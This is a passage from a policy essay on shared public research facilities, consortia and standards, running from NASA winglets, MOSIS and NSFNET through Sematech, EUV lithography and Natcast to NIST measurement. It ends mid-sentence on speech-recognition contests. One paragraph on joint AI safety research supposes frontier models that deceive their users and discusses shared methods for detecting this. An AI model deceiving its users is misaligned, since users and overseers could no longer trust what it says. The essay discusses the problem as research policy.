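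One lasting result was the winglet, a small upright surface at the tip of a wing. Air pressure is higher under a wing than above it, so some air curls around the tip and forms a whirl that wastes energy. A winglet reduces this loss. Richard Whitcomb, an engineer at Langley, developed the idea in 1974 and predicted in 1976 that it would reduce drag by 4% to 8%. In NASA's flight tests on a KC-135, a military tanker, winglets improved fuel efficiency by 6% to 7%.

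Airflow at the wingtip differs from one aircraft to another, so each manufacturer had to design its own winglets. NASA shared the cost of test flights with companies, including flights on a Douglas DC-10 in 1978 and 1979. Douglas put winglets on the DC-10's successor, the MD-11. But foreign companies were often quicker to adopt winglets. An Israeli business jet had them first, and a manager of the NASA programme was surprised to see them on a European Airbus in the early 1980s.

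Roger Sant, an official at the Federal Energy Administration, had warned the Senate in 1975 that nobody had checked whether airlines would still want such aircraft in ten years. He was partly right, since the two projects that promised to save the most fuel, an advanced propeller engine and a way of smoothing the airflow over the wing, worked technically but didn't become commercial products after fuel prices fell. A public facility can remove an idea's technical risk without giving companies a reason to buy it.

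### Student chips on shared wafers

For chip designers, the problem was the cost of masks, which carry the pattern of the circuit. A factory uses a set of masks to make chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The set costs about the same whether it carries one design or fifty, so a student who needs a few copies of one small chip would have to pay for a whole set.

MOSIS, a non-profit service at the University of Southern California that began with DARPA funding, combined many customers' designs on one set of masks and sent each customer the chips made from its design. If the masks and wafers for a production run cost $100,000 (an invented figure), 50 customers sharing the run equally would each pay $2,000 instead of the full amount.

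Companies and government agencies paid MOSIS for space on the wafers. Production runs started on a fixed schedule, often with part of the wafer empty, and from August 1980 MOSIS gave this space to students for free. In USC Viterbi's *USC's Free Chips-for-Students Program Marks a Quarter Century* (2005), MOSIS director César Piña compared the arrangement to a bus that leaves on time, with students in the empty seats.

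From 1990 to 2003, 66,539 students learned chip design in courses connected with MOSIS, and the programme made 13,734 designs, about one for every five students. In 2003 it made 852 student chips, which would have cost $6.7 million at market prices, or nearly $7,900 each.

The market price overstates both what MOSIS spent and what students gained. The silicon would otherwise have gone to waste, and few students would have paid $7,900 for a chip. MOSIS's main extra cost was one to two weeks of staff time per run, mostly spent answering students' questions. DARPA and the NSF paid for this from 1985 to 1996. When their funding ended, MOSIS continued at its own expense.

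The number of students doesn't measure what they learned, and the university that published these figures also ran the service. But making a real chip would plausibly help students learn. Don Bouldin, who taught the subject at the University of Tennessee, said students checked their work more carefully because they knew the chip might fail. Michael McCorquodale had three versions of a chip made while he was a doctoral student at Michigan. The third worked, and he founded a company to sell it and became a paying MOSIS customer.

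Students' chips were usually small and often made with older manufacturing processes, but the skills and some of the ideas carried over to commercial chips. In the early 1980s, David Patterson's students at Berkeley designed some of the first RISC processors, which use a small set of simple instructions. Sun Microsystems later used the same approach in its SPARC chips.

### NSFNET, from 1987 to 1995

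The NSF's first national network opened in 1986 and connected five supercomputer centres and an atmospheric research centre. It carried 56,000 bits per second and was overloaded within a year. The NSF wanted a much faster replacement to serve all of higher education but could not afford it alone, so in June 1987 it invited bids that included contributions from companies.

Merit, a group of Michigan universities, won with two partners, the computer maker IBM and the telephone company MCI. Frazer, in *NSFNET*, Merit's final report on the project, gives these contributions:

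- The NSF paid $57.9 million over seven and a half years.
- The state of Michigan paid $5 million.
- IBM supplied the computers that directed traffic, along with software and engineers.
- MCI supplied the lines at a reduced price, along with staff.

Nobody has published a reliable total for what IBM and MCI contributed. Estimates at the time ran as high as $100 million, but neither company would confirm a figure, and critics thought IBM's equipment was worth much less than supporters claimed. We therefore can't say how much private money each public dollar attracted.

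IBM and MCI both wanted experience as well as good publicity. IBM had trouble connecting its machines to university networks, which used the internet's open protocols, and MCI knew how to carry voice calls but not data. At first, MCI's engineers tested a line and said it was working properly, while Merit's measurements showed that half the data was being lost.

The network opened in July 1988 with 13 sites and lines that carried 1.5 million bits per second. Traffic doubled within a month and then about every seven months. By late 1991 the partners had increased the speed thirtyfold, after a year in which engineers sometimes worked more than 100 hours a week.

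The network's success led to a dispute over who could use it. The NSF allowed only traffic that supported research and education, but companies wanted to connect too. In 1990 IBM, MCI and Merit set up a non-profit company, ANS, to run the network, and in 1991 ANS created a subsidiary to sell commercial services. New internet providers such as PSI and AlterNet complained that the NSF was competing with them unfairly. Universities worried that they would pay more for a worse service. Congress and the NSF's inspector general questioned the partners about the arrangement.

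Steve Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, thought the government should stop supporting a service once anyone could buy it. The NSF published a draft plan in 1992, received 240 pages of comments and issued the final version in 1993. It replaced its network with four exchange points, run by telephone companies, where commercial providers could pass traffic to each other. For four years, it paid the regional networks that served universities a shrinking subsidy to buy connections from any provider that joined the exchange points. The NSF shut down its network on 30 April 1995. By then, the network connected more than 50,000 smaller ones, up from about 200 in 1988.

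There is better evidence that the NSF gave universities a fast network before they could buy one, and withdrew without cutting them off, than there is for Frazer's claim that NSFNET was the main catalyst for the growth of computer networks around the world. Merit had an interest in making that claim. Commercial providers were already appearing by 1990, so the internet would probably have grown without NSFNET, though perhaps later.

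### Comparing the costs with one company's budget

These facilities were affordable partly because companies' own products cost much more. In the table, the Intel figure comes from Intel's accounts and the aircraft figures from Mowery.

| Facility | Public cost or value | One company's spending |
|---|---|---|
| All of NACA's work, 1929 | $0.8 million | DC-3, 1930s: about $3 million to develop |
| Tunnels and test centre, 1949 law | Up to $236 million | DC-8, 1950s: nearly $112 million to develop |
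| MOSIS student chips, 2003 | $6.7 million at market prices | Intel's R&D that year: about $4.4 billion |
| NSFNET, 1987–1995 | $63 million from the NSF and Michigan | IBM's R&D: more than $4 billion a year |

The wind tunnels authorised in 1949 are the exception, since they cost about twice as much as developing one airliner. But they formed a national system for military and civilian aircraft, and engineers could use them for many designs. Boeing later spent $1 billion developing the 747, over four times what the 1949 law had authorised for the tunnels, before adjusting for inflation.

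A computing cluster that could train a frontier model would be much harder to afford. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the hardware in xAI's Colossus, the leading cluster in March 2025, cost $7 billion. That figure excludes electricity and staff, and is about twice what the federal government spent on all non-defence AI R&D in fiscal 2025. The hardware cost of leading clusters was doubling every year.

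A public cluster would also be harder to share than a wind tunnel. Aircraft makers could take turns in a tunnel because each test was fairly short. If a frontier training run took a whole cluster for three months, only four companies a year could use it, with no time left for academics. Companies that already have larger clusters would have little reason to move their secret models to a public one.

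A public cluster could also fall behind quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading clusters doubled every nine months. If that trend continued, a public cluster that matched the world's best when it opened would have a sixteenth of the leader's performance after three years (four doublings). NACA's tunnel became too slow for some work after about six years, but engineers could still use it for other tests. An old cluster also remains useful, but not for the frontier experiments that would have justified its price.

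A cluster for many small users is much closer to MOSIS. Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of Britain's public AI Research Resource, opened fully in 2025 at a cost of £225 million. It has 5,448 processors, less than 3% as many as Colossus had. If each academic team used four processors, it could serve 1,362 teams at once. The British government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030.

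### Public AI computing in the United States

Four processors is a realistic figure. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

The main American response is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and AI models from government agencies and companies. A pilot programme supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, one of the five centres on the NSF's 1986 network. The award is for running the resource rather than buying a new cluster, but the same amount would have bought about 1,000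 of Colossus's 200,000 processors.

Even free computing tends to go to people who already have more of it. From 2014 to 2023, the universities that do the most research accounted for about 71% of the users of the NSF's national computing resources and about three quarters of the computing time. This might be because most computing researchers work at those universities. But smaller universities have fewer staff who can help with applications and software, and MOSIS's experience suggests that beginners need that help as much as they need the equipment.

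The Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads, involves far more money. On 22 July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, which they chose from more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. That is an average of about $18 million per project, and fewer than 6% of applications succeeded. As explained earlier, the money is not for research on AI itself. (Companies' gifts to the mission's consortium are separate.)

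Large awards with short deadlines also suit established teams. Allen and Taufer point to a $293 million Genesis funding call in March 2026 that gave applicants about six weeks to complete the first phase. The average award would pay for a serious experiment, but the same $5 billion could give 50,000 researchers $100,000 each. The choice depends on whether a government wants a few experiments that universities could never afford or wants many people to try many ideas.

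Governments also have to decide whether to own computers or pay for researchers to rent them. The NSF built its network when universities couldn't buy an equivalent, and switched to subsidies once they could. Researchers can already rent AI processors from many companies, so by Wolff's reasoning the government should subsidise the users and leave the equipment to the market. Subsidies would also spare the government from owning a cluster that ages quickly. But a government that owns a cluster can reserve it for research when commercial demand is high, and can let researchers change low-level software in ways a commercial provider might forbid.

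Using companies' spare capacity, as MOSIS did, would be even cheaper, but AI companies have less to give away. The empty part of a wafer had no other use once the production run began, whereas a company can often use idle processors for its own experiments or sell time on them.

### Working a year or two behind the frontier

Older AI capabilities become cheap so quickly that researchers may be able to do without the newest models, just as MOSIS students could do without the newest factory. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

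At the average rate, we can estimate how long researchers with a small budget would have to wait. If an experiment at today's frontier costs R times what they can afford, the wait in years is

t = log R / log 13

An experiment that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in 1.8 years, and one that costs 1,000 times too much in 2.7 years. If prices keep falling at this rate, even a very large funding gap becomes a fairly short delay.

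The calculation covers the cost of using a finished model, not how quickly training a new one becomes affordable, and some findings appear only in large training runs. It also assumes that someone offers a cheaper model with the same score, and that the score reflects the ability the researcher wants to study. A small model might match an older, larger one on science questions but behave quite differently in other ways.

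A two-year delay matters for some research, but it matters little for teaching students, building software tools or developing a method that should work on any model. Older models can even be better for some purposes, because researchers can check new results against earlier studies of the same model. Companies often withdraw old models, sometimes in the middle of an academic project, whereas a public facility can keep running any model whose parameters are available to download.

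Two years is too long a delay for research on the risks of the newest models. If a weakness exists only in a model that a company released last month, experiments on older models may miss it, and millions of people may have used that model by the time an equally capable one is cheap. Public computing alone can't solve this, because even a researcher with 10,000 free processors would need the company's permission to examine the model's parameters.

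## Joint research by government and chip makers

A research consortium is a joint programme in which competing firms, sometimes with government, pay for research and all use the results. Companies that use a shared facility, by contrast, can keep their results to themselves.

Rivals can gain from joint research when they buy from the same suppliers. If ten chip makers use the same kind of machine, a more reliable version helps all ten, but none wants to pay for the improvement alone. Rivals can also gain when they face the same technical obstacle, such as printing finer lines on silicon, because otherwise each would run similar experiments. Sharing is easiest when the results don't decide who wins customers, so chip makers are more comfortable pooling their tests of a supplier's machine than their designs for a new processor.

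Cooperation between rivals can also break competition law. In 1984 Congress reduced that risk by giving registered research consortia a partial exemption.

### Sematech and its turn to equipment suppliers

Japanese chip makers took a growing share of the world market in the early 1980s, and in 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American producers could threaten national security. Fourteen American firms, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, then formed Sematech, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". Its budget was about $200 million a year, and DARPA paid just under half.

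*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each Sematech member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $50 million would have paid 2%, and a firm with sales of $5 billion only 0.3%. Smaller companies complained about the fees and about having to send their best engineers away. About 220 of Sematech's 400 technical staff were on loan from members, for 6 to 30 months, at its site in Austin, Texas. Several executives thought these loans were the best way to get the results back to their companies.

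Sematech never sold chips. At first it bought manufacturing machines and experimented with them on its own production lines, but it soon shifted to paying equipment makers to develop better machines. Its spending on projects with these companies rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget.

Sematech's members shared the same equipment suppliers, so helping those suppliers made sense, but they also sold to firms outside Sematech. The original rules made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any machines developed with Sematech's help. That gave firms a reason to join, but it cost the suppliers sales. After strong criticism, Sematech suspended the rule in 1991 and let members have new machines six to nine months early. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had given up developing manufacturing processes in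 order to hand out grants.

The American chip industry recovered in these years, and Sematech often got part of the credit. But the dollar had also fallen, Japan had signed a trade agreement on chips, and the market was moving from memory chips towards microprocessors. Intel, which paid Sematech about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million as a result. This is one member's own estimate, but it is more direct evidence of Sematech's effect than the industry's recovery.

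### Did members do more research or less?

Irwin and Klenow tried to find out what Sematech did to its members' research budgets. They considered two hypotheses.

Under the commitment hypothesis, members agree to pay for research that none of them would do alone. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of ten firms. No single firm would pay for it, but it is worth $30 million to the ten combined. If they all commit to paying a share, total research spending rises by $10 million.

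Under the sharing hypothesis, the consortium does research once that its members would otherwise each have done themselves. Suppose ten firms would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine. If the consortium tests it and shares the results with all of them, total spending falls from $100 million to $10 million and the firms learn just as much.

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993. Only six of Sematech's 14 members were among them, because the sample left out companies such as IBM whose main business was not chips. After Sematech opened, R&D rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales at member firms, but from 7.4% to 11.3% at the others. Some of the difference might have come from new, research-heavy firms entering the industry, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each firm's usual R&D, its R&D the year before, its age and changes across the whole industry.

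They estimated that membership lowered a firm's R&D, including its payments to Sematech, by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales. A reduction of 1.4% of sales would mean that members spent about $300 million less on R&D in 1991 than they otherwise would have, lowering total R&D in the sample by 9%.

Their model shows how little duplication is needed to produce this result. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches them, the consortium's budget is 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar of consortium research replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member's total R&D changes, as a percentage of sales, by

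1 − 28θ

Here θ is the amount of a member's own research, in dollars, that each Sematech dollar replaces. With no duplication, θ is zero and R&D rises by 1% of sales. A fall of 1.4% means that θ is about 0.086, so each Sematech dollar would have replaced about nine cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14.

This weakens the case for the subsidy. Firms that save money by working together have a good reason to do so without public help, so the government may have paid for work they would have done anyway. Sematech may still have succeeded, since avoiding duplication was one of its aims and getting the same knowledge for $300 million less would meet it. The study also compared members only with non-members, so it could not measure any benefit that reached both.

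### *SEMATECH Revisited*

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reanalyzed the same data and found serious errors. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for R&D relative to sales with those for R&D relative to assets, and had misplaced a decimal point. With all firms weighted equally, the fall in R&D from 1970 to 1993 was 0.01% of sales instead of 1.04%. With firms weighted by assets, it was still 1.53%, so the finding depended heavily on the largest companies.

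The sample had problems too. Twelve of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in producing chips, and another 11 made only simple components such as single transistors. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates became less precise, perhaps because Sematech's effect changed as its work did. They concluded, with little confidence, that Sematech seemed to have reduced its members' R&D "somewhat".

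They also disputed what a fall would mean. Suppose two firms each need $30 million of groundwork before they can spend $20 million on a product of their own, and each product would earn $45 million. Alone, each firm would have to spend $50 million, so neither goes ahead. If they share the groundwork, each pays $35 million and both go ahead. Sharing research alone has then raised total R&D from nothing to $70 million. In other models, R&D falls when firms commit to joint research. We therefore can't tell from the direction of the change which hypothesis is right, or whether the subsidy was justified.

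Spillovers to outsiders would be a better argument for the subsidy. Flamm and Wang describe a study of share prices in which John Horrigan found some evidence that firms outside Sematech gained when Sematech announced technical progress.

Public funding for Sematech ended in 1996, and its members then paid more than before. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain evidence that Sematech was worth having, at least for many of its members. It doesn't show whether rivals would have started working together without public money. I find it plausible that they needed that money, since they had to join before they could know what membership was worth, but nobody has tested this.

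### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

In a later collaboration, chip makers paid the government's laboratories. Chip makers use light to print a circuit pattern from a mask onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Most materials, including the glass in ordinary lenses, absorb this light, so the machine has to steer it with special mirrors.

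National laboratories developed extreme ultraviolet lithography in the late 1980s as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. When budget cuts threatened the work, chip makers worried that the technology would be lost. In March 1997 a group led by Intel, which included Motorola and AMD, agreed to pay three laboratories $250 million to continue (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*). A laboratory history from 2026 puts the programme at $300 million. From then on, companies paid the whole cost of development, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*.

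The laboratories had skills and equipment that chip makers lacked:

- Lawrence Livermore knew how to make and test the mirrors, which need precise coatings of many thin layers.
- Sandia developed the light source and put the machine together.
- Lawrence Berkeley measured how well the parts worked, using a synchrotron, a large research machine that produces very bright light.

The laboratories were also used to building large, unfamiliar devices with teams from many fields. One team had to keep the mask so clean that, if it were the size of the continental United States, nothing larger than a basketball could land on it. Within four years the laboratories had built a complete ten-ton test machine.

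The industry once doubted EUV. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation*, Rick Stulen, who helped lead the project, recalls that people at an early Sematech meeting voted it the worst of the options for printing smaller circuits. Two years later they voted it the most likely to succeed. If EUV's early funding had depended on the first vote, the work might have stopped. A consortium is good at finding problems its members already agree on, but it may reject an unusual idea that a public laboratory can pursue.

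### How ASML became the only maker

American companies had already lost most of the market for lithography machines when the agreement began. Schacht and McLoughlin put the American share at less than 10%, while Nikon of Japan had half. When Intel's group discussed licences with Nikon, critics objected that a foreign competitor would get technology that American taxpayers had paid for. Supporters replied that the group was now paying for the work and should be free to choose the best manufacturer.

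Nikon never got its licence. The Dutch company ASML joined the project in 1999, after promising to buy parts and do some of its work in the United States. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the main remaining American maker of lithography machines. Making EUV reliable enough for a factory took most of the next two decades. ASML relied on specialised suppliers such as the German optics company Zeiss. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC pledged €1.38 billion towards ASML's research, several times what Intel's group had promised the laboratories. Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV, and when chip makers started using it for mass production, around 2019, ASML was the only company selling the machines.

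American public research therefore helped create a Dutch monopoly. Whether the United States lost by this depends on what would have happened otherwise. If only American firms had been allowed to use the technology, it might have had no capable manufacturer. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD now sell processors that TSMC makes with ASML's machines, so the United States got much of the benefit even though it did not get the equipment business. Sematech also became more international. It turned away a Japanese company in 1988, but by the early 2000s five of its 13 members were foreign.

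### The CHIPS Act and Natcast

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium of government and companies that would do research, build prototypes and train workers. The Biden administration created a non-profit, Natcast, to run it, and four days before leaving office agreed to pay Natcast $7.4 billion.

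Some of the people involved in Natcast took imec, a Belgian chip research centre, as their model. Imec opened in 1984 with only government money, but by 2024 companies supplied 75% of its budget, according to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025). Natcast's planners hoped that Natcast too would eventually support itself.

In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared the agreement void. He argued in *Natcast CEO Letter* (Lutnick, 2025) that a department can't create a corporation to do its work unless a law specifically allows it, and that the CHIPS Act did not. The Justice Department agreed, although it had informally suggested the opposite to the previous administration. Natcast dismissed most of its staff, and the government cancelled funding for three planned facilities. One of them, in Albany, New York, would have given researchers access to EUV machines.

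The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, took over the centre. It now invites proposals for $10 million or more and urges applicants to offer taxpayers a financial return. Its first award under this approach went to xLight, an American company developing a more powerful light source for Dutch EUV machines. NIST announced in December 2025 that the government would receive $150 million of xLight's shares in return for up to $150 million, and it signed the final award in June 2026 (NIST, 2026). xLight plans to start using its prototype on existing EUV machines in Albany in 2028.

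Other money has gone to individual companies. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026) covers up to $389 million for the supply of energy semiconductors. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026) covers up to $100 million for a quantum computing company.

The xLight award partly resembles Sematech's grants to equipment makers, since many chip makers could use a better light source. But funding one company at a time doesn't give rivals a place to agree on shared problems or learn from each other's engineers. The government may earn a profit, but it is paying for development, which companies already have the strongest incentive to fund. The change was also sudden, and a former official told Zhang that many companies, having spent years working with Natcast, might not take part in whatever replaced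 it.

### What frontier AI companies could share

AI companies also share suppliers. The leading American ones train their models mostly on processors that TSMC makes with ASML's machines, whether Nvidia or Google designed them. But chip supply is a poor subject for an AI consortium. While processors are scarce, a company gains by having more of them than its rivals. Better manufacturing would eventually help everyone, but only chip and equipment makers can do that research, and they already work together at imec.

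Security is a more promising subject for joint research because every frontier company needs to stop thieves from copying its models' parameters, and many use similar hardware. Together they could pay suppliers to build servers that are harder to break into, much as Sematech paid for better machines. Few customers choose a model for its developer's security, so a company would lose little by sharing the results. The work would also cost far less than training a frontier model.

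Safety methods vary more in how much a company gains by keeping them secret. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so the company that invents it may not want to share it. Companies have less to lose by sharing a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. Each could try the method on its own models and compare results with the others without showing anyone the models. Engineers on loan, as at Sematech, could help repeat the tests. But the members would still control what the consortium studied, and might avoid questions with embarrassing answers.

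Money is probably not the main obstacle. In the earlier example, a $10 million project was worth $3 million to each firm. Four AI companies could pay $2.5 million each and still gain more than they spent, without a subsidy. They could also build on the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which helps members exchange information about safety and security. A government could do more by clarifying which kinds of cooperation competition law allows than by funding the research.

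The government could also offer expertise that companies can't hire, as the laboratories did with EUV. For example, AI companies need to know whether a model gives dangerous help with nuclear weapons, but much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, on a filter for conversations involving such help. If other companies used the same filter, the government would not have to repeat the work for each of them.

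### The Genesis Mission Consortium

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has its own consortium, which began in February 2026. By July it included all 17 of the department's national laboratories and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies (Department of Energy, 2026). In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (prepaid computing time) (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

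That is 12 times Sematech's yearly budget, before adjusting for inflation, but the two figures measure different things. Sematech's members paid mostly in cash, while credits can cost a company less to provide than their stated value, especially if it has idle computers. The student chips described in the previous section had a similar gap between price and cost.

Genesis also differs from Sematech in purpose. Sematech's members paid for research on their own manufacturing problems and used the results. The Genesis companies are mainly supplying products that scientists will use in other fields, much as IBM and MCI did for NSFNET. Like Intel's group in the EUV project, they are supporting work at national laboratories, but Intel's group was paying for a particular technology that it wanted to use.

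Some of the companies also receive public money. IBM will give up to $50 million in access to its quantum computers over five years and will lead one of the department's projects, according to GovConWire. Companies took part in more of the mission's first 278 awards than universities or national laboratories did, and one funding round required large teams to include a private partner. We can't say how much the companies contribute on balance without knowing what the credits cost them and what they get back.

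The credits could pay for some research on AI itself, if the department allowed it. But if they give scientists only an ordinary customer's access, they will be more useful for designing a new battery than for finding out how a company's model works.

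## Standards and common measurements

Rival companies can also agree on how to connect or measure their products, which costs much less than sharing a research programme. A technical standard is a published specification, such as the width of a screw thread or the layout of an email, that many makers follow so that their products fit together or reach the same quality. A common measurement is a method that gives the same answer in any competent laboratory, often because the laboratories check their instruments against identical samples.

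Standards and common measurements become more useful as more firms adopt them, which makes them a poor private investment. A firm that develops a measuring method gains little unless its rivals use it too, and it can't easily charge them once they do. NIST, which has studied the economics of its own work, expects companies to pay for some of these tools, but fewer than they need.

Firms also disagree about whose standard to adopt. Suppose two firms would each gain $10 million if their products worked together, but switching to the other's design would cost $6 million. The firm that switches would net $4 million, and the other would gain $10 million. Both firms would do better with either design than with no shared standard, but each has a reason to wait for the other to switch. A government can try to end the wait by paying for a place where the firms can negotiate, or by choosing a design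 itself.

### Internet protocols and the failure of GOSIP

The American government tried both approaches with computer networks. Computers exchange data by following protocols, which are rules for formatting and handling messages. In 1973 Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf began work on TCP/IP, a pair of protocols for connecting separate networks. IP routes small packets of data from one network to another, and TCP makes sure they arrive complete. DARPA paid groups at Stanford, University College London and the company BBN to turn the idea into a working system, according to the National Academies.

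Engineers have maintained these protocols since 1986 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Its first meeting brought together 21 people from government agencies and their contractors, according to the website CircleID. A meeting in late 1992 drew 633 people from 266 organisations. Anyone could join a working group by asking to be on its mailing list, and the groups had to put their drafts online. A steering group of senior participants decided which drafts became standards.

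Public money paid for the IETF's organisation rather than for particular protocols. Cerf (1995) recalls in *IETF and the Internet Society* that most of it came from DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and the Energy Department. One NSF award gave the non-profit that ran the IETF's secretariat $1,126,018 for August 1995 to November 1997, or less than $500,000 a year. The award also paid for a plan for the secretariat's long-term funding. The Internet Society, a non-profit that Cerf helped to found, had given $225,000 in 1993 and nothing in 1994, then budgeted $250,000 a year. The IETF cost the government little partly because employers paid for most of the engineers' time.

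Meanwhile, the government had committed to a rival set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which international standards bodies were writing. This looked reasonable because European governments and most commercial network companies had made the same choice. From August 1990, a rule known as GOSIP required federal agencies to buy networking equipment that followed a selection of the OSI protocols. The government hoped its purchases would create a market for OSI equipment.

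According to the website History of Computer Communications, agencies found few OSI products to buy and a confusing range of options within the protocols, so they kept buying TCP/IP equipment that already worked. They could also comply with the rule without switching protocols. *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022) quotes a history noting that GOSIP specified what agencies had to buy but not what they had to use, and that many network managers went on running TCP/IP.

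In May 1994 a federal panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs, according to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994). The panel recommended that agencies choose their own protocols, considering cost and which products were on the market. By January 1996 agencies no longer had to buy OSI products, according to Mulvenna and Boland's *Data Communications Strategy* (1996).

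Governments can choose a standard as well as fund the process that develops one, as the US government did with TCP/IP. DARPA required it on all its research networks from January 1983, and the NSF selected it for NSFNET. DARPA also paid to include it in a version of the Unix operating system that many universities used, so thousands of people got the software with their computers.

The main difference was that DARPA had tested TCP/IP for years on its own networks before requiring it, and the software was available when the requirement took effect. GOSIP required products that companies had barely begun to make. Governments can choose a standard successfully if people already use it and can report what goes wrong. A process like the IETF's is safer when nobody yet knows which design will work, because engineers can drop a bad one without changing a federal rule. (This is only one success and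 one failure, and TCP/IP also had a head start.)

### Measuring materials for chip makers

NIST's work with the chip industry began in 1955 with $30,000. Judson French, an engineer who later ran NIST's electronics laboratory, received $10,000 of it. When he asked companies what they needed, they argued over who would tell him first, and each wanted him to adopt its own method (French, 1999, *The NIST Electronics and Electrical Engineering Laboratory*).

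The most urgent problem was measuring resistivity, which is how strongly silicon resists an electric current. Manufacturers needed to know it to within 3%. One silicon supplier had to add 15% to its measurements for deliveries to one of a large customer's buildings and subtract about 10% for deliveries to another. At another factory, the measuring instrument was disturbed every time someone switched on a heater on the far side of a wall.

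Companies let French's team into their factories because NIST was not a competitor, a contractor or a regulator. The team later discovered that many firms had the same faults in their chips' wiring, but each thought it was the only one and hid the problem. Firms had told NIST that they could measure resistivity precisely enough only by destroying the sample. NIST showed that a commercial four-probe instrument could do it without damage if used in a carefully defined way. In tests at several companies' laboratories, this method was about ten times better than existing practice, and it became the basis for five industry standards. Companies estimated that it saved them more than $30 million in buying and selling silicon, over 100 times what the work had cost.

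French was describing his own programme, and the companies' estimate came from people who liked it. *Economic Analysis of NIST's Low-k Materials Characterization Research* (Rowe, Gallaher and colleagues, 2008), an evaluation that NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI, gives more detail. It covers a problem from the 1990s, when chip makers were packing wires closer together and the material between the wires began to slow the signals down. Suppliers offered dozens of new insulating materials, most of them porous, and each had data showing that its own was suitable. But the suppliers used different tests, so chip makers couldn't compare the results, and choosing badly could waste tens of millions of dollars on new equipment.

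Sematech asked outside laboratories to test the materials. NIST offered to measure five properties, more than any other applicant. From 1998 to 2006 it examined about 180 materials without knowing who had made them, and Sematech sent the results to its members and to the suppliers.

Rowe and colleagues asked companies what they would have done without this service. At least a dozen said they would have repeated part of the work for two or three years, though most would have tested fewer than half as many materials. The table gives the savings in 2008 dollars.

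| | Savings that companies reported | Estimate for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the NIST work | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Companies' R&D savings | $8.4 million | $30.5 million |
| Savings per dollar, after discounting | $2.54 | $9.25 |

The smaller estimate, $8.4 million, is safer. The companies interviewed held 80% or more of each market, so the jump to $30.5 million suggests that only some of them could put a figure on their savings. The companies also had trouble separating NIST's results from those of other laboratories that Sematech had hired. But both estimates leave out any benefit from better or earlier chips. The companies weren't willing to say that NIST's work had brought the new materials into use sooner.

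NIST also invented an X-ray method for measuring the pores, but few companies adopted it because a rival technique was cheaper. Companies valued the routine testing more, and several were disappointed when it ended.

Companies pay for most measurement themselves. *Economic Impact of Measurement in the Semiconductor Industry* (Gallaher, Rowe and colleagues, 2007) estimates that the industry and its research organisations spent $12.3 billion on better measurement from 1996 to 2006, with benefits of $51.3 billion by 2011. Very little of that spending was NIST's, though the estimate is sometimes quoted in support of NIST. NIST made a small, specific contribution, a comparison that every firm wanted and no supplier could make credibly.

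### Speech recognition and translation contests

AI researchers once had the same problem as the chip makers. In the 1960s and 1970s, each speech laboratory tested its system on its own recordings, so nobody could tell which system was better. John Pierce of Bell Labs complained in 1969 that the field attracted money without producing reliable knowledge. Three years earlier, government funding for machine translation had collapsed after an official review found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation.

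From the mid-1980s, DARPA tied its funding for speech research to common task evaluations, public contests in which all teams work on the same data and are scored in the same way. NIST ran them, usually once a year:

1. Every team received the same recordings and transcripts for training its system.
2. NIST released new recordings that no team had heard, and kept the correct transcripts.
3. The teams sent back their systems' transcripts by a deadline.
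4. NIST scored them all with the same software, and the teams met to explain their methods.

The score was the word error rate,

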